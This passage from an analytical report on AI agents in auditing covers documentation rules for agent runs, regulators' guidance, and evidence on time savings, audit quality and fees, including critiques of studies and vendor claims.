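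ISA 230 does not require auditors to keep superseded drafts or notes of preliminary thinking, and much of an agent's log resembles these. But AS 1215 requires the file to include information the auditor has identified that contradicts the final conclusion on a significant issue, and ISA 230 requires auditors to document how they dealt with such inconsistencies. If an early step showed that Harbour was paying more slowly and the final report omitted this, an auditor who saw that result should keep it and explain why it did or didn't matter.

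The FRC lets teams that run an AI tool more than once judge whether to document the key aspects of every run or only the last. Suppose an agent flags Marlow in 80% of runs. If the team runs it five times, there is a 67% chance that at least one run misses Marlow. If the team documented only that run, the file would not show the £248,000 loss. It is safer to record the number of runs, the reason for each repeat and any differences between the results, even if the file documents only one run in full.

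### When an inspector gets a different answer

An inspector might rerun the agent and get a different result because the data has changed, the vendor has updated the model, or the model's answers vary from run to run. If the firm saved a copy of the data and recorded the model version, the inspector can rule out changed data and see whether a model update could be the cause. An agent that flags Marlow 80% of the time would miss the debt in about one rerun in five, even if the data and model were the same.

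Audit work is not necessarily unreliable because software can't reproduce it word for word. The documentation standards require that a reader be able to understand the work, but they don't require exact reproduction. PCAOB staff take a similar view of firms' quality controls, saying that QC 1000 does not specify that someone evaluating a control must perform it again.

How much the different answer matters depends on what evidence supports the conclusion. If the rerun misses Marlow, the administrator's letter still supports the loss. But suppose the original run flagged nothing, the team relied on that result, and the rerun flags a customer who owes £900,000. The inspector then has good reason to ask what other evidence the team had that the customer would pay. If there was none, an exact copy of the first log would only prove that the agent had missed the customer. Conclusions that depend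 on an agent finding nothing therefore need the most support from other tests.

### What inspectors have found

CalCPA's article reports that recent PCAOB inspection reports contain AI-related deficiencies, mostly in journal-entry testing. Firms had used AI to find anomalies without documenting how they calibrated the algorithm, what data it used or how they evaluated false positives. The article treats this as a deficiency whether or not the AI's output was correct, but it mentions no penalty. It doesn't name the reports or say how many audits were involved, so it is weak evidence of how common the problem is.

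Inspections of AI agents will take longer to appear. DataSnipper, an audit software vendor, says UK inspections have not caught up with the use of AI on audit files, largely because of a one-year lag. This fits the FRC's report that its inspectors had seen only limited use of generative AI. The lack of criticism so far therefore doesn't show that firms' files are good enough.

### How regulators' approaches differ

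The FRC has published the most detailed guidance. ICAEW's *How helpful is FRC guidance on generative and agentic AI* (2026) calls this March 2026 guidance a world first for audit regulators. The law firm DAC Beachcroft notes that it creates no new standards, and the FRC says that it will still assess firms only against the existing ones. A firm can therefore depart from the guidance if it can show that its own approach meets those standards, though many firms will probably treat the FRC's examples as the minimum.

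The PCAOB offers less guidance on AI specifically. In spring 2026, commenters urged it in dozens of letters to put AI and private equity's stake in accounting firms at the top of its agenda, according to Bloomberg Law's *Audit Board Pressed to Redesign Oversight for AI, Fraud Risks* (2026). The PCAOB's current agenda includes a research project on data and technology but no project for an AI standard. Its projects on fraud and on companies' ability to stay in business may also consider technology.

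PCAOB staff also plan guidance on what they call "super intelligence", covering its use by companies in financial reporting and by auditors. The agenda does not define the term, but the PCAOB says auditors are increasingly using it, so it presumably includes today's language models and agents.

Since June 2026, firms have been able to ask PCAOB staff for an informal view on questions about its standards through the Firm Consultation Process (2026). The announcement covers the standards generally and does not mention AI, although CalCPA describes the process as one for new AI questions. The PCAOB does not plan to publish the requests, but it may issue guidance on common ones. If a firm asks how to document an AI agent's log, other firms may not learn the answer.

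The auditing standard setter for private companies in the United States is considering guidance on generative and agentic AI, according to Accounting Today's *AICPA Auditing Standards Board plans future projects*.

The Dutch financial markets regulator, the AFM, made AI tools in audits a supervisory priority for 2026. Alkan reports that the AFM had already published 12 "building blocks" for controlling audit tools, covering areas such as governance, data quality and security. In Germany, the WPK, the chamber of public accountants, updated its guidance on AI in June 2026. The German standard IDW PS 861 is for auditing AI systems themselves, so it does not cover how to document an agent's work on receivables. Canada bases its auditing standards on the international ones, so the IAASB's revisions should eventually apply there. Canadian firms that audit US-listed companies must also follow the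 PCAOB's standards.

### Should there be new rules for AI?

Supporters of more specific guidance argue that uncertainty keeps firms from using good tools. Remarks to a PCAOB advisory group, *Fall 2025 SEIAG Advisory Group Meeting* (2025), called for clear principles on validating models and documenting their use, and for criteria that inspectors could apply fairly. When the SEC (2024) approved the PCAOB's amendments on technology-assisted analysis, it cited PCAOB research finding that perceived regulatory uncertainty may make some auditors reluctant to adopt new technology. According to CalCPA, most firms assume the existing standards allow AI, but the PCAOB has not formally confirmed this.

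CalCPA reports that a PCAOB board member warned against inspectors asking firms to "turn over every rock" in their AI documentation. If inspectors did this, an AI procedure might cost more to defend than a manual sample, even if it found more errors. A firm that can't predict what an inspector will ask for also has a reason to keep everything, which makes its files harder to use.

The main argument for relying on existing principles is that standards take years to change, while AI models change within months. QC 1000 will take effect 31 months after it was adopted. The IAASB published an earlier draft of a revised ISA 500 in 2022 and does not expect the final standard until late 2027. A rule written for the language models of 2022 would hardly have covered agents. Detailed rules can also encourage firms to complete a checklist instead of asking whether the evidence is good enough.

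Both sides largely agree that partners must still supervise the work and that an agent's conclusion needs support to count as evidence. They disagree about what satisfies these duties, such as how many runs to record or how much testing justifies relying on a tool. Guidance seems better than new standards for most of these questions, because worked examples can answer them and regulators can revise examples faster. But inspectors would need to follow the guidance in practice, or firms would still not know what to expect.

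According to the IAASB's technology catalogue (2026), auditors want clearer definitions of the technology terms in the standards. Changing the standards themselves would help with this narrower problem, because guidance can't fix a term that two standards use differently.

A few strict rules may also be justified where an AI agent supplies the main evidence for a large balance and nobody repeats its work. Generally worded standards leave too much discretion to an audit firm that benefits from using its own tool. A regulator could require the firm to record the tool's miss rate in testing, its version and the number of runs. These requirements would suit almost any model, so they would not become outdated when a new one is released.

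## Measuring savings and the effect on audit quality

An AI tool saves testing time, but certifying the tool, reviewing its output and documenting its use take time. To decide whether the tool is worth using, a firm has to count all these hours and find out whether its audits have become better or worse.

### When a tool pays for itself

Suppose a firm spends 800 hours certifying a tool. On each audit the tool saves 30 hours of testing but adds 10 hours of other work, half of it reviewing the output and half following up flags. The firm recovers its investment after

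800 ÷ (30 − 10) = 40 audits

If it forgot the 10 added hours, it would expect to break even after 27.

A higher false positive rate can cancel the gain. Suppose the tool checks 10,000 items on each audit, nearly all of them correct, and each flag takes 15 minutes to follow up. A false positive rate of 0.2% then produces 20 false flags, which take five hours to follow up.

| False positive rate | False flags per audit | Hours added | Net hours saved | Audits to break even |
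|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 0.1% | 10 | 7.5 | 22.5 | 36 |
| 0.2% | 20 | 10 | 20 | 40 |
| 0.4% | 40 | 15 | 15 | 54 |
| 0.8% | 80 | 25 | 5 | 160 |
| 1% | 100 | 30 | 0 | Never |

A firm that pilots the tool on clients with tidy records may see a rate of 0.2%, then lose the whole saving when it moves on to clients with messier records.

The hours also differ in cost. If juniors who cost £40 an hour did the testing, and managers who cost £100 an hour do the review and follow-up, the firm saves £1,200 on testing and spends £1,000 on the managers' work for each audit. If certification also costs £100 an hour, the firm needs 400 audits to break even instead of 40.

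Suppose monitoring and recertification take 200 hours a year. A firm that uses the tool on 50 audits a year still saves 800 hours after that upkeep, so it breaks even in the first year. A firm with ten audits saves 200 hours and spends them all on upkeep, so it never recovers the hours it spent on certification. Small firms therefore have the most to gain from sharing the work of testing with others.

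### What to measure

| Measure | What can mislead |
|---|---|
| Hours | Teams get quicker as they learn about a client, with or without AI |
| Fees | They are a negotiated price and may not follow costs |
| Misstatements found | A higher number may mean a better audit or worse accounts |
| Restatements | They are rare, arrive years late and depend on somebody finding the error |
| Inspection results | Inspectors see few audits, and usually choose riskier ones |

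Hours are the easiest saving to measure well. The count should include partners, specialists and any central team that runs the tool, or the saving may just be work that has moved to people who weren't counted. To separate the tool's effect from ordinary learning, a firm could randomly choose which of its suitable audits get the tool first. If the yearly change in hours typically varies by about 10 percentage points between audits, 63 audits with the tool and 63 without would give the firm an 80% chance of detecting a 5% saving. A large firm could run this trial in one year.

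When counting misstatements, the firm should record which procedure found each one. If a tool finds 12 and the ordinary tests would have found 10 of them, the gain is 2. The firm can measure this by running the tool and the ordinary tests in parallel.

Restatements, in which a company corrects accounts it has already published, are closer to what investors care about. But only about 3% of the US company accounts in the main study of AI and restatements, described below, later had a material restatement. To have an 80% chance of detecting a fall from 3% to 2%, researchers would need about 3,800 audits with the tool and as many without. The main study also allowed up to three years for mistakes to come to light. A similar study of accounts for 2026, which most companies will publish in early 2027, could not finish until about 2030, and the tools will have changed several times by then.

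A rise in restatements can mean that audits have improved. *Client AI Adoption and Auditing* covers US public companies' own use of AI from 2010 to 2022. Companies that put AI into their products became more likely to restate their accounts, but not more likely to have material misstatements. The researchers take this as a sign that auditors were watching these companies more closely and catching more errors.

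Inspection results arrive sooner but cover few audits. According to BDO's *ARAQ (Annual Review of Audit Quality) report* (2026), the FRC reviewed 14 of the firm's audits in its latest cycle and rated seven as good or needing only limited improvement. Even if the 14 were a random sample, the share across all the firm's audits could be from 23% to 77%. The results also lag behind firms' use of AI, since the FRC published them in July 2026 for accounts with year ends as early as June 2024.

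Combining results from many regulators gives a larger sample but doesn't make AI's effect on audit quality clearer. Ho (2026) reports that, in an international survey of audit regulators, the share of inspected audits with at least one finding fell from 47% in 2014 to 26% in 2022, then rose to 35% in 2025. Firms were adopting more AI during both the fall and the rise. ICAEW's *Audit monitoring insights 2026* (2026), however, reports that the files it examined in 2025 were better overall. Inspectors' choice of audits and changes in the standards could easily hide any improvement or decline caused by AI.

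A firm could get a faster answer by having experienced auditors redo part of the work on a random selection of finished audits, some with the tool and some without. None of the six largest UK firms was formally measuring its tools' effect on quality at the time of the FRC's 2025 review.

### AI hiring and restatements before language models

The main study of AI and restatements is by Fedyk and colleagues (2022). They used online résumés to count AI specialists at the 36 largest US audit firms from 2010 to 2019. They classed an employee as a specialist if, for example, the job description mentioned machine learning. The specialists' share of all staff rose from 0.08% to 0.37%.

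The researchers then asked whether firms that had raised this share the most over three years had better results, controlling for size, industry, growth, debt and other differences between the audited companies. The table shows the results associated with an increase of one standard deviation, which was 0.07 percentage points, or seven more specialists per 10,000 employees.

| Outcome | Change |
|---|---:|
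| Any restatement | −5.0% |
| Material restatement | −1.4% |
| Restatement of revenue or accruals | −1.9% |
| Restatement involving the SEC | −0.3% |
| Audit fees after one, two and three years | −0.9%, −1.5%, −2.1% |
| Accounting staff after three and four years | −3.6%, −7.1% |

The fall in staff was among juniors, whose numbers were 11.8% lower after four years.

The researchers call the first figure a 5% reduction in the likelihood of a restatement. Judging by their statistical model, they probably mean percentage points, which would lower the average rate from 14% to 9%. That is a surprisingly large effect for seven people in every 10,000 to have, so AI hiring may partly be a proxy for something else, such as better management.

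Fedyk and colleagues tested other explanations. Neither the clients' own AI hiring nor the audit firms' hiring of people with general software and data skills accounted for the result. The link was also stronger where they expected AI to help more, for example at older companies with more data. But the audit firms chose when to hire AI staff, so the study can't fully establish that AI caused the improvement. The study covers thousands of audits, but they come from only 36 firms, so the estimates are probably less certain than they look.

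*How Does Artificial Intelligence Shape Audit Firms?* (Law and Shen, 2024) disagrees with the earlier analysis about jobs. Law and Shen studied 648 US audit offices from 2011 to 2019, comparing changes at offices after they hired their first AI employee with changes at offices that had none. The offices that hired one had 4.3% more auditor jobs afterward, mainly at junior and mid-level. When Law and Shen reran the earlier analysis, its result on jobs appeared to hold only if the model included both firm size and Big Four membership, which largely overlap.

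The office comparison has its own weakness, because a growing office may hire both AI specialists and auditors. Law and Shen tried to correct for this by using the local supply of AI talent to predict hiring, but cities with many AI specialists may also have more work for auditors. Law and Shen compared offices, whereas Fedyk and colleagues found that an office's own AI hiring hardly mattered once they accounted for the whole firm's.

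Law and Shen found that audit offices with employees in AI roles had fewer material restatements and gave more accurate opinions on whether a company could stay in business and whether its internal controls worked. But they found no evidence that AI lowered the total cost of an audit.

Both studies end in 2019, about three years before ChatGPT's release. The AI they cover was mostly used to spot anomalies, match records and read scanned contracts. It did not plan audits or write working papers. Nobody appears to have published a comparable study of how language models affect hours, fees or restatements in actual audits.

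Evidence on single tasks is easier to find, but it doesn't show how much time is saved on a whole audit. Law and Shen cite research in which drones and counting software cut the time for a stock count from 681 hours to 19. If counting stock took up 5% of the time spent on an audit, this 97% reduction would shorten the whole audit by less than 5%.

### Generative AI in bookkeeping

The best field evidence on generative AI comes from accountants who prepare the books rather than from auditors. Choi and Xie (2025), in *Human + AI in Accounting*, surveyed 277 accountants and analysed hundreds of thousands of transactions from 79 small and medium-sized firms that used one company's AI bookkeeping software. Accountants who used AI supported 55% more clients a week and shifted about 8.5% of their time away from routine data entry. Firms with AI also closed their monthly books 7.5 days sooner.

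These accountants were preparing accounts, not auditing them. A bookkeeper who assigns a payment to the wrong account can correct it next month, and an auditor may catch it. There is no similar later check on an auditor's mistake, so audit firms would have to spend more of the saved time on review.

The reported gains may be overstated even for bookkeeping. The firms chose whether to use AI, and the ones that did may already have been better run. A blog post, *Some good news for human accountants in the face of generative AI* (2025), points out that nearly all of the people surveyed either used the software company's product or worked for the company. Satisfied users are more likely to stay customers and to answer the company's surveys.

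The study is more useful to auditors as a warning about the records they will receive. According to Stanford's business school, senior accountants stepped in when the software's confidence dropped, while juniors were more likely to accept entries even when it had marked them as uncertain. CFO Dive reports that 62% of accountants in the survey worried about errors. If a client's bookkeeping becomes faster but a junior accepts doubtful entries, the auditor may have to do extra work that offsets some of the client's saving.

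### Where the 40–60% figure comes from

*Agentic Artificial Intelligence in Auditing* (2026), a review of 47 studies, reports in its summary that AI agents reduce time by 40–60% and errors by 15–25%. Neither figure is well supported when traced back to its source.

The body of the review gives these ranges for time:

| Work | Time saved | Studies |
|---|---:|---:|
| Journal entry testing | 45–65% | 4 |
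| Analytical procedures | 35–50% | 3 |
| Control testing | 50–70% | 5 |
| Preparing documentation | 40–55% | 4 |
| Collecting evidence | 60–75% | 3 |
| Whole audit | 30–45% | 6 |

So the figure for a whole audit is 30–45%, not 40–60%. The higher range may have come from averaging all six rows, which gives 43–60%, but it makes little sense to average single tasks with whole audits. The discussion section gives a third range, 30–70%. The table doesn't name the studies behind each row, so readers can't check whether the hours in those studies included review and follow-up.

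The figure for errors changes meaning between sections. In the body, agents found 15–25% more material misstatements than traditional procedures. In the summary, this becomes 15–25% fewer errors, and in the conclusion, presumably by mistake, a 15–25% increase in the rate of errors. Finding 15–25% more misstatements does not necessarily leave 15–25% fewer undetected. Suppose the accounts contain 20 misstatements. If a traditional audit finds five and the agents find six, the agents find 20% more but leave only about 7% fewer undetected. If a traditional audit finds 15 and the agents find 18, the agents again find 20% more but leave 60% fewer undetected.

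The review cites two journal articles for this result. A search for the exact title of the first, on error detection rates, found no such paper. The reference may contain a mistake, but the figure has little support until somebody locates the article.

The rest of the evidence is also thin. Only eight of the 47 studies are empirical evaluations, and 14 are conceptual. The review's most impressive example, a system that checked 2.4 million journal entries in three hours with 92% precision, comes from the blog of Trullion, which sells accounting software. The example doesn't include a recall figure, so the system could have missed most of the misstatements.

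Other vendors' figures need the same care. Fieldguide, which sells audit software, reports in *The AI Adoption Paradox* that 90% of the people it surveyed say AI reduces workloads, but this figure reflects opinions rather than measured hours. The paper also uses an invented scenario in which a firm automates evidence collection and delivers in half the time. The large audit firms' own statements, such as KPMG's about Project Exponential, are no easier to check.

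### Who keeps the savings

So far, clients are not paying less overall. Ideagen's *Audit fee trends 2026* (2026) reports that total audit fees at companies that report to the SEC reached a record $18.7 billion for the 2025 financial year. Average total fees per company rose by 7%, from $3.14 million to $3.36 million. This average seems to include fees for other services, because $18.7 billion divided among 6,674 companies is only $2.8 million each. The average also rises when small companies leave the market, even if no company's fees change, and the number of companies is at its lowest in 20 years.

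Audit fees can rise even if AI saves money, because wages and new requirements push them up. AI may have slowed the increase, which would fit the small reductions that Fedyk and colleagues found. The partners Law and Shen interviewed gave three reasons why fees had not fallen: the initial investment in AI, the continuing need to comply with auditing standards, and higher pay.

KPMG International, which coordinates KPMG's national firms, told its auditor, Grant Thornton UK, to pass on savings from AI and threatened to find another auditor, according to unnamed people quoted in The Irish Times' *KPMG pressed its auditor to pass on AI cost savings* (2026), a reprinted *Financial Times* report. The company's filed accounts confirm that the fee fell 14%, from $416,000 for 2024 to $357,000 for 2025, but don't give the reason. KPMG International also argued that its books were fairly simple and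 that Grant Thornton knew them well after several years, which are both ordinary reasons for a lower fee. Neither firm would comment on the negotiations.

KPMG International said publicly that AI can also add costs and that its most powerful effect on audits will probably be better quality. Better quality is the usual argument for letting firms keep the savings and spend them on deeper work. For example, the wholesaler's auditor could use the 20 hours from the first example to confirm 40 more customer balances, at half an hour each. If five of the 300 customers are fictitious, as in the earlier example, raising the number of random confirmations from 60 to 100 increases the chance of including at least one fictitious customer from 67% to 87%.

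The case for lower fees is that clients can't see whether auditors use the time AI saves to do better work. FERF's *Audit Fees Stable, But One-Third of Finance Leaders Are Questioning the Value* describes a survey of 95 finance professionals, who split evenly on whether AI had improved audit quality. Some of them saw faster processing but little extra insight, and wondered where the savings were going. They are poorly placed to judge the quality of work they don't see, but their question about the money is fair, because a firm that does the same tests in less time and charges the same fee has raised its profit.

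Clients can win large discounts without any saving from AI. The same announcement states that organisations cut their fees by 25–30% by inviting competing bids, even when they kept their auditor, but FERF's longer account, *Audit Fees Hold Firm, Relationships Are Evolving*, attributes this to "at least one respondent". A cut of that size may reduce the firm's profit or the work done on the audit.

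The second possibility is the main danger in demanding discounts early. If the wholesaler's audit takes 1,000 hours, a net saving of 20 hours is 2%. If the auditor accepted a 14% fee cut and wanted to keep the same income per hour, the team would have to cut another 120 hours, perhaps by testing less. Investors would bear much of the harm from a weaker audit, but they take no part in the fee talks. KPMG International's chief financial officer led its talks, and at any company the person in that job is responsible for the accounts the auditor has to challenge.

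If an audit has known weaknesses, it therefore seems better to use the savings for deeper work first. Inspectors still find at least one weakness in about a third of the audits they examine. If the work is already sound and the savings are proven, there is little reason not to share them with the client. Either way, the board members who oversee the audit need to know how many hours the tool saved after review and follow-up, and how the team used them. FERF advises finance leaders to ask their auditors how spending on technology has changed the audit's scope, depth or price, and a firm that has measured its hours properly can answer with figures.
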